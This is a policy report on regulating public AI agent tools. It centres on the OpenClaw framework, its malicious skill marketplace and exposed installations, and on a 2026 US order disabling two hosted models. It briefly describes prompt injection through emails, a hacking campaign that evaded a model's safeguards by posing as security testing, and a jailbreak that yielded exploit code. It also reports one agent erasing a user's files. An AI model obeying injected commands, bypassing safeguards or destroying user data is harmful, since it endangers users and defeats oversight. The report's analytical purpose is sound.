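# Can regulators still intervene once AI agent tools and playbooks are public?

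## Agent tools, playbooks and the ways a regulator can intervene

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with limited human supervision. Firms use agents to write software and handle office work, and individuals use them for errands on the web. Much of an agent is digital material such as program code, text files and, in some cases, the AI model itself. Once this material is published and enough people have downloaded it, no one can withdraw every copy. This spread, or diffusion, matters to regulators because the parts that process a firm's invoices can also help someone defraud the firm.

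Publication limits a regulator more for some parts of an agent than for others, because anyone can keep the files indefinitely, but a company can quickly switch off the services it runs.

### The layers of one agent

For example, the owner of a small firm might want an agent to read supplier invoices that arrive by email and enter them in the accounts. She installs an agent framework (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of planning and acting. She adds a skill file, a packaged set of written instructions that explain how suppliers lay out their invoices, which tax codes apply and when to stop and ask her. She also gives the framework access to the firm's mailbox and the accounting service.

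When an invoice arrives, the framework sends the email and the instructions to a language model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. In the loop that Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe in *When AI Agents Attack*, the model then generates a plan and selects a tool, the system executes the action, and the model evaluates the outcome before the next step. Such a system can chain dozens of actions without human input. If someone replaced the invoice instructions with instructions on forging invoices, and the mailbox with a list of strangers, nearly everything else in the agent would stay the same.

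| Layer | Who holds it | Free to copy? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer or a cloud company | No | The provider |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who has downloaded it | Yes | No one |
| Agent framework | The developer if closed, anyone if published | Yes, once published or leaked | No one, once copies spread |
| Skill files and playbooks | Authors, sharing sites, every downloader | Yes | No one, once copies spread |
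| Computing power | Cloud companies and owners of hardware | No | The cloud company, if rented |
| Accounts and credentials | The issuer and the user | Credentials yes, accounts no | The issuer |
| Services the agent acts on | Banks, email providers, websites | No | The operator, by refusing access |

The model takes up two rows because its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, may be secret or public. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Nearly all relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which users reach only through a provider's servers. A provider can withdraw a hosted model like these. In June 2026, a United States government order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for every customer. No one can do the same to an open-weight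 model, because anyone can download, run and modify its weights. But a user of an open-weight model may still reach it through a company. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a Russian espionage group whose data-stealing program queried an open-source model through Hugging Face, an American firm that hosts models for others.

Seven of the 30 agents in the index had an open-source framework, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenClaw is a well-known open-source example from outside the big laboratories. Closed frameworks can also leak. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, and then used a copyright request to have more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. By then one programmer had used AI tools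 to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and the rewritten version stayed available.

A regulator can intervene at the physical layer, which is computing power. A small model runs on a laptop, but the largest open-weight models need hardware that most people would have to rent, and a cloud company can end a rental. If someone owns the chips, a regulator can't cut off access unless the police seize them.

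Credentials differ from every other kind of file in the table because their issuer can make every copy worthless at once, even though they are as easy to copy as text. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, exposed 1.5 million access tokens through a badly configured database. Anyone who found the tokens could use them until the issuer cancelled them.

The services an agent uses can refuse it if they recognise it, but often they cannot. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that a website could check, and that six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from.

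No single company controls the whole stack, so laws that assign responsibility to one party are awkward to apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem in *Regulating AI Agents*. They also argue that rules written for a discrete model or system will probably miss risks that arise only when someone uses an agent. That seems right for the invoice agent, because nobody can tell from any one layer whether the invoices are real.

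### Why playbooks spread so easily and do so little alone

A playbook consists of written instructions, prompts or skill files that tell an agent how to carry out a kind of task. It is the easiest layer to copy, mostly because it is small. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined public skill files and found that the main instruction file had a median size of 4.8 kilobytes, roughly two pages of text. About 60% of the packages that could be downloaded contained only that file. The paper counted some 2.0 million public skills in the first half of 2026, against 37,000 in a January snapshot. The count removes duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the true figure is lower. Anyone can paste such a file into a message or reword it in an afternoon, and a filter that looks for the original text will miss the reworded version.

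A skill file has no effect unless a framework loads it and a model follows it, and models vary greatly in how well they do so. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and framework on 87 tasks, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with carefully chosen ones. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, improved only from 16.0% to 20.1%, still far below the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 achieved in the same framework without skills. With skills, GPT-5.5 passed 67.3%.

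A playbook can make up for some missing capability once the model is good enough to use it. GLM 5.1, a mid-ranking model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 32.7% to 58.4% with skills, above GPT-5.5's score without them. On cybersecurity tasks, the average across all combinations rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that smaller models tended to gain relatively more than larger ones in the same family, although a few models barely benefited.

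Those results come from good playbooks, matched to the task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by having agents search a collection of 34,198 real skills. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of tasks when the researchers forced it to load the right skills. It passed 38.4% when it had only general ones from the collection, three percentage points above its score with none. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with such general skills than with none. Most of the two million public files are probably of little use to anyone, including harmful users, and the concern is the small number of good ones.

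Agents cannot reliably write good playbooks for themselves. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own playbooks ("skills") before starting work, all three scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did without any. That gives some reason to care about expert playbooks for attacks, since the models of early 2026 could not easily replace the expertise in them. People can also follow a playbook themselves, without a model.

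### Five kinds of intervention

Withdrawing copies means deleting the material or compelling its holders to delete it. This works while few people have the file and someone knows who they are. It failed after the Claude Code leak. Anthropic had a clear legal right and a cooperative website, and it removed thousands of copies, but the techniques in the code remained public.

A regulator can instead leave the copies alone and make them harder to find, by having search engines, code-sharing sites and skill marketplaces delist them. This could reach many skills, because marketplace records supplied nearly 1.8 million of the 2.0 million that Li and colleagues counted. Having to search also hinders agents. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of tasks when it already had the right skills and 40.1% when it had to search for them in the large collection. But a person needs to find a file only once and can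 then share it, so delisting mainly deters casual users.

Other measures target something users still need after they have the file. A control point is a person, company, service or physical input that many users depend on and that a regulator can reach, such as a hosted model, a cloud provider or a payment account. Determined attackers use control points too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had run a hacking campaign through Claude, a model whose owner could monitor them, with the model doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. The attackers got past its safeguards for a time by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, so a control point's usefulness depends on how well its operator can spot misuse.

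Regulators can punish harmful uses of agents, such as fraud or break-ins, without restricting the technology. The British government leaned towards this approach in 2022, with a strategy that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as leaving AI itself unregulated while existing regulators governed its use. The legal basis for this approach remains once agent tools are public, since forging an invoice is a crime whatever software produced it. However, the culprit can be hard to find. About 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts, and Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that agents often carry no visible sign of whom they act for.

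Protecting the targets means making the mailbox, the bank or the network harder to harm. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave early access to organisations that maintain critical software so that they could repair the flaws first. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could complete a 32-step simulated network intrusion but struggled against a hardened and actively defended system. Unlike the other measures, such defences work against every copy of a tool, including copies nobody knows about, but someone has to install them on each target.

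Of these five, only withdrawal depends on getting the copies back. A published tool often cannot be recalled, but concluding that nothing can be done also requires separate evidence about models, accounts, offenders and targets. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that having measures available means they will work. A regulator may have several measures that together achieve little.

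### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators also struggle to decide when to act. Collingridge (1980) named this problem the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so deeply embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) analyzes Collingridge's argument that to avoid a harm, someone must both know it is coming and be able to change the technology, and that usually one of these conditions is missing. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but no one could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but other technologies had developed around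 the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it, both without much expense or difficulty. He called this property corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. His other remedies included keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched any one becomes. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with his remedies.

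Croy has two objections. First, the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge ruled out. Second, most technologies sit somewhere between total ignorance of their consequences and total entrenchment. It was much easier to forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 than those of the motor car in 1908, because people had lived with cars for so long.

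The point about forecasting also applies to agents. Police forces and banks know enough about fraud and network intrusion to guess what a good attack playbook would do before anyone has used it.

The other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that control slips away gradually as people come to depend on a technology, fits hosted models better than published files. A provider can still change a hosted model years later, though doing so disrupts customers more as they come to rely on it. The power to withdraw a published file can vanish within days, when the file has hardly any users and has harmed no one. One agent can therefore have a layer that can no longer be recalled and another that can still be corrected.

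By his standard, publishing the weights of a powerful model is among the hardest decisions to correct, while offering the model as a hosted service first is much easier to reverse. Open-weight models have so far tended to trail the best hosted ones, which gives regulators and defenders some time to observe what a capability does and prepare before people can download a model that has it.

### How much harm a measure prevents

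Whether a measure is worth taking after release depends on how much harm it still prevents once people can work around it. Some users will switch from the restricted tool to an unrestricted substitute, which is called displacement. A rough test needs four numbers: the harmful uses per year, the share of those uses that need the control point, the share of those that the measure stops, and the share of stopped users who switch to a substitute.

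Harm prevented = uses × share that need it × share stopped × (1 − share who switch)

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful uses of agents in a year.

- 80% need a hosted model, which makes 800.
- The provider stops 60% of those, which makes 480.
- Half of the stopped users switch to a substitute that works as well, so 240 harmful uses go ahead anyway and the measure prevents 240.

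The provider could truthfully announce that it had blocked 480 harmful uses, but only 240 of those would be prevented, because the other 240 would still happen by another route. In total, 760 harmful uses would still happen: those 240, 320 that the provider failed to block and 200 that never needed a hosted model.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the provider gets better at detection and stops 90%, the measure prevents 360 harmful uses. If open-weight models improve until only 40% of harmful uses need a hosted model, it prevents 120, even if the provider is just as diligent. If 90% of the stopped users switch, it prevents 48.

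The 80% figure is probably the hardest of these to defend. Staufer and colleagues found that mainstream commercial products depend heavily on three model families, but people planning a crime have reasons to choose other models.

Assuming that the substitute works equally well may understate the measure's effect. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 67.3% of tasks with skills, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed 54.0% in the same framework, or about 80% as many. If harmful tasks followed the same pattern, which is very uncertain, the 240 displaced attempts would do as much damage as 192 of the original attempts, and the measure would prevent the equivalent of 288.

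The formula also leaves out the harm the measure does to legitimate users. An order that shuts down a hosted model for all customers raises the share stopped to 100% and, with the other figures unchanged, prevents 400 harmful uses instead of 240. But it also takes the model away from customers who use it only for harmless work such as processing invoices.

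## OpenClaw: an open-source agent that spread before regulators acted

In the invoice example, the agent framework was one of the layers that nobody can withdraw once copies spread. OpenClaw is probably the best-documented case of a framework spreading this way. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. By mid-March 2026, the Dutch data protection authority had warned people against using it, and China had told its state enterprises and government agencies to keep it off office devices.

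### From a weekend project to a foundation

OpenClaw began as Warelay, a small program that relayed WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced its names through the code history, which starts on 24 November 2025 and shows that Warelay became CLAWDIS and then Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that the name Clawdbot was too close to Claude, the name of its model, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later.

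The project became popular that same week. By 29 January it had more than 85,000 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it, and 11,500 forks, which are complete copies of the code under other accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that this took about a week. Steinberger, in *Introducing OpenClaw*, reported two million visitors in one week. The project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks by 2 March, and 346,000 stars by the end of April, according to ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026).

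Stars measure curiosity more than use. The forks matter more to a regulator because tens of thousands of copies would remain if the original were deleted. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that in April the project claimed more than three million users, but the figure is hard to check because the software runs on people's own machines.

Enthusiasm for OpenClaw was especially strong in China, where users nicknamed it "the lobster". Dozens of Chinese companies, from Tencent to MiniMax, released similar tools within weeks, often containing OpenClaw. The Wire China describes long queues at events where company staff installed OpenClaw for people. The central government wants more than 70% of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing to use agents by 2027. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built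 on OpenClaw, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). At the same time, Chinese regulators were warning about the software.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. On 30 August the OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0, which TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) describes as easier to set up. The project was still releasing new versions in October. Regulators therefore have an organisation to contact, but the foundation controls only the official version because the licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code.

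### What OpenClaw needs in order to run

OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's computer, and the user gives it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A background program called the gateway passes each message to an AI model, then uses whatever permissions the user has granted to carry out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a web page or deleting a file.

The gateway usually connects over the internet to a hosted model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, using the user's own key. OpenClaw also works with DeepSeek's open-weight models, which a user with enough hardware can run at home. Most skill files come from ClawHub, the project's public registry, where outsiders can upload their own.

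To be useful, the agent also needs the user's credentials for email, calendars and other accounts, which makes an installation valuable to thieves. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) records that malware stole configuration files, keys and memory logs from OpenClaw users in February 2026. Attackers can also hide commands in an email or web page without breaking into the machine, and the model may follow those commands as if the user had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

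By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many people changed this setting, or put OpenClaw on a rented server and left it open to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents and uses OpenClaw as its case study, attributes the exposure to misconfigured software containers, cloud deployment and users' deliberate choices.

### Counting the harm

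Several security companies scanned the internet for exposed installations, copies of OpenClaw that a stranger could reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* provided the first widely used count, which rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported a count by another security company, Bitsight.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | How they were counted |
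|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, by the title of the control page |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz, all those seen over the period |
| February | 135,000 | The security company SecurityScorecard, by technical traits of the server's response |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, with Censys' scanner and a similar method |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Second-hand figure in *ASTELD* |

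The two figures for late March differ by a factor of eight, so none of these counts should be taken as the true number. They also measure how many installations were exposed, not how many were broken into. Censys found that most of the installations it could reach still required a secret token to use. The more worrying group was the roughly 15,000 that, according to ClawSpiral, attackers could take over directly through a known flaw.

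The malicious skill files are better evidence of actual attacks, because people wrote them in order to steal. Researchers found more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February, many posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. The skills' documentation led users to download password-stealing malware, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The security company Koi then found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%.

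Other figures are close to that one but measure different things. Snyk, another security company, found critical security problems, including malware and other serious flaws, in 13% of the skills on ClawHub and a second site. The Dutch authority said about a fifth of plug-ins appeared to contain malware. None of these percentages measures how many people installed a bad skill.

The most misleading headline figure is the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It counts accounts, and nobody knows how many had a working agent behind them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that opened its whole database, which listed about 88 agents for each human owner. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so anyone with a short script could create millions of agents.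 People could also post while pretending to be agents.

The leak was still serious because, besides the agents' access tokens, it exposed private messages, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's team closed the last hole at 01:00 the next day. Because a single company ran the database, it could protect every user in under three hours. When researchers find a flaw in OpenClaw itself, the maintainers can publish a fix just as quickly, but each owner has to install it.

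Some users lost data without being attacked. A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that he asked QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw, to sort his files into two folders, and that it permanently erased dozens of documents. Others reported large bills from agents left running in the background. These are individual complaints, and there is no count of them.

### China: advice for most users and limits for state bodies

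China's industry ministry first warned about OpenClaw in February, after finding people running it with inadequate security settings, but did not ban it. Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* reports that the ministry told organisations to audit what they had exposed to the public network and to strengthen identity checks and access controls.

On 10 March CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issued an alert about OpenClaw's weak default settings (TechNode, 2026). The next day the ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" through its vulnerability database. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises the list, which advised users to install official updates, limit internet exposure and grant as few permissions as possible.

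The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, gives specific advice for each setting. An office should run OpenClaw on a separate part of its network, keep complete logs and bar unapproved installations from its internal network. A developer should run it in a virtual machine or sandbox, without administrator rights, and have a person approve important operations. The advice is sensible, but it would be hard to follow for a retiree who got the program at a promotional event.

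Also in March, authorities told state-run enterprises and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office devices, and told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. According to CyberDesserts, the restriction also covered personal phones connected to company networks. The state probably needed no new statute for most of this, since it was instructing its own offices and companies. In a notice carried by Huanqiu, authorities told industrial firms to follow existing guidelines on industrial control systems and, in principle, to give OpenClaw no system-level permissions.

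Later in March the cyberspace authorities published best practices for individuals, companies and cloud providers. On 8 May, three Chinese government bodies jointly issued guidelines on agents in general, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions that prepare for a policy framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), an official Q&A on the guidelines, gives phone assistants, assistants built into devices and cloud-based agents as examples of agent products. Products like these are generally run by a company that a regulator can contact.

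Mills' *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that in September China published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which extends to agents and open-source models. In November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, joined a voluntary pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including ways to verify agents and better defences against malicious use. A pact among large companies does little about copies of OpenClaw that people had already downloaded in February.

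### The Netherlands: a warning backed by data protection law

On 12 February, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data, such as financial records, employee files and identity documents. PPC Land reports that the authority also asked parents to check whether their children had installed such a system at home.

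The authority gets its legal power from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It can order an organisation to stop processing personal data and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority stressed that the GDPR's duties apply whether the software is open-source or commercial. If an accounting firm gave OpenClaw access to its clients' files and a malicious skill copied them, the firm would have to show that it had taken appropriate precautions.

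These powers don't reach everyone involved. The GDPR puts its duties on whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, and on those who process it for them. A programmer who only writes and publishes the software normally does neither, so the authority has little hold over Steinberger. The law also exempts purely personal or household activity, which covers much of what someone does with an agent and their own mailbox. The authority can therefore punish a careless company but only advise a teenager who makes the same mistakes at home.

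The authority seems to have seen this gap, because it also asked for confirmation that agents like OpenClaw fall under the EU AI Act, whose product rules could keep unsafe applications off the market. Whether the act covers free software is a separate, complicated question. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament on 29 April that existing law applies to autonomous assistants in several ways. She cited the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and limit risks such as fake accounts and bots. She still advised great restraint with OpenClaw and conceded that it can be unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does.

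Other governments also chose to advise. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (28 May 2026) acknowledged that agents improve productivity and referred readers to a government case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement on the risks, which the Chinese University of Hong Kong passed on.

### Did exposure fall?

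CyberDesserts argues that it did, crediting press coverage and security warnings for a 53% fall in the count, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 on 31 March. But the first number comes from SecurityScorecard and the second from Censys' scanner. CyberDesserts considers the two methods comparable, but figures for the same month can differ by a factor of eight, so a twofold difference between two companies' counts is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

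Censys' own counts instead nearly tripled, from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 at the end of March. This comparison is also flawed, because the January search looked for control pages that still carried one of the project's two earlier names, while the March search identified the software differently. The published counts are consistent with exposure either rising steadily or peaking in February and then halving.

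Even a real fall in the number of exposed agents would overstate the improvement, as CyberDesserts itself notes. Closing the open port removes an agent from the scan, but the agent keeps all its permissions and any malicious skills it has loaded.

There is better evidence that the March restrictions left private use in China largely unaffected. About half of the installations in the 31 March count ran on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, with about 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. In January, Censys had found at least 30% of the installations it counted, or roughly 6,500, on Alibaba's servers, so Alibaba's number had probably grown. The restrictions did not target these users. Whether state offices complied is unknown, because an internet scan can't detect a program running on a computer inside an office network.

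### Which measures reached whom

Most of the official measures asked users to act, which was a natural choice because users decide what permissions to grant and where to install the software. But this approach is slow, because perhaps millions of people must each read, understand and follow the advice. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line, yet the queues in China suggest that many such people installed it anyway.

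Cloud companies look like the most neglected control point. If three of them host half of all exposed installations, a regulator could ask those three to scan their own networks, warn affected customers and close the port unless a customer asks for it to be open. That would have reached some 31,000 installations. China's March guidance did cover cloud providers, but no large effect was visible in the exposure count at the end of the month. Tencent also had a commercial reason to make installation easy, because it was promoting its own version.

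Regulators could also target ClawHub much as they would a company, since whoever runs a registry can check uploads before anyone downloads them. According to CyberDesserts, ClawHub had no meaningful vetting at the time. Better checks would have protected the many users who get their skills there, though ThaiCERT reported that attackers were also posting malicious skills on GitHub.

A model provider could also refuse requests from OpenClaw or charge more for them. This would inconvenience many people, most of them harmless users. Many would switch to rival models, which the framework supports, and Chinese developers had already adapted it to DeepSeek's. Banning individual accounts for malicious use would be more targeted.

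Regulators can intervene more easily when a company hosts the agents. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba began withdrawing user-made custom agents from their Doubao and Qwen services before China's rules on humanlike AI were due to take effect on July 15. The agents ran on the companies' servers, so users had no copy to keep running.

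No regulator could have recalled the code after January, but it could still be changed. CNCERT's main complaint was about default settings, which the maintainers choose. A safer default reaches everyone who installs or updates the official version, including people who never read a government notice. The Chinese and Dutch measures, however, placed demands on users and organisations. Version 2.0, released in August, was easier to install, but it still did not turn on its sandbox automatically, and it stored passwords and keys unencrypted.

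Rules for the maintainers would also have had limits. Developers of forks don't have to adopt a safer default, and Chinese companies were already shipping their own versions. A rule that names OpenClaw would not cover the same code under a different name, which is a practical problem because the project had three names in one week.

### Was existing law enough?

There is a good argument that existing law was enough. Writing a skill that steals passwords is a crime in most countries, and a company that lets an agent leak its customers' data already faces the GDPR. Employers, including the Chinese state, can decide what runs on their computers. Courts can handle disputes over damage. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to software AI, so harm alone does not make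 a provider liable. According to the official commentary Yablonskaya describes, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. Much of the reported damage also fell on people who had chosen to install the software and could remove it.

The opposing argument is that these laws mostly work after the damage is done, and only if someone can be held responsible. A court can't make a stolen password secret again. People who write malicious skills are hard to find, household users are largely outside the GDPR, and the maintainers had no clear duty to ship safe settings. One proposal in China is to give agents IDs that lead back to their owners. This would help find someone to hold responsible when an agent causes harm, but it wouldn't identify a person who uploads a skill file anonymously.

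Regulators were not especially slow. In November 2025 they would have seen a hobbyist's tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and even in late January Censys found only about 1,000 exposed installations. The Dutch warning came about two weeks after the surge. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a very short timescale, because OpenClaw went from first meriting a regulator's attention to having more than 11,000 forks in perhaps a week.

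The criticism that regulators acted too late is stronger when it concerns general rules. Without foreseeing OpenClaw, they could have required skill registries to check uploads for malware and distributors to ship agents with the sandbox on. Browser extensions and phone apps had already shown the risk of letting strangers publish add-ons to software that holds people's passwords. Such rules would not have stopped the code from spreading, but they could have made the official version and its registry safer before most people installed OpenClaw.

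## The United States order against two hosted models in June 2026

A company can switch off a model it hosts, whereas nobody could have recalled OpenClaw's code. On Friday 12 June 2026, the United States Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

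### What triggered the order

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

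Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have spent hours asking for a fix without explaining why it was urgent.

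In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as his reason the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it.

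In Anthropic's own tests, however, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

### From a licence requirement to a shutdown

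Lutnick's letter required a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the key sentence. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore covered a hospital in Britain, a German exchange student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's engineers.

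The order allowed an American in Chicago to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and one business account may serve hundreds of employees of many nationalities. Anthropic could perhaps have sorted its users over several weeks by checking identity documents, as banks routinely do, but the order took effect immediately and every mistake risked a penalty.

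The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 pm. His account, though only one user's, suggests the shutdown took less than five hours.

### Deemed exports

American export law covers information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain technology and software to certain places or people. Under their rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

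Suppose a chip company in Texas employs an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa. If a colleague shows her controlled design files, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company needs any licence it would need to email the files there. If she becomes a permanent resident, she no longer counts as a foreign person, so the rule no longer applies to her.

The rule covered Fable 5 only if the model was controlled technology, the user was a foreign person, and giving that user access counted as a "release". Lutnick tried to settle the first point with the letter itself, which was an "is informed" letter. BIS can send these privately to one company to impose a licence requirement at once, without public consultation, and had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

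Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in listed countries. Neither ground clearly supports the order. The regulation covers only listed countries, but the order applied worldwide, including to Canada and Britain. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the act requires for emerging technologies.

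### Is using a hosted model an export?

It is harder to say whether anyone exports anything when a foreigner asks a model a question and gets an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights would apply to some of the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

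The government has a more promising argument about the models' outputs. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular outputs. Most answers are also unrelated to any controlled item.

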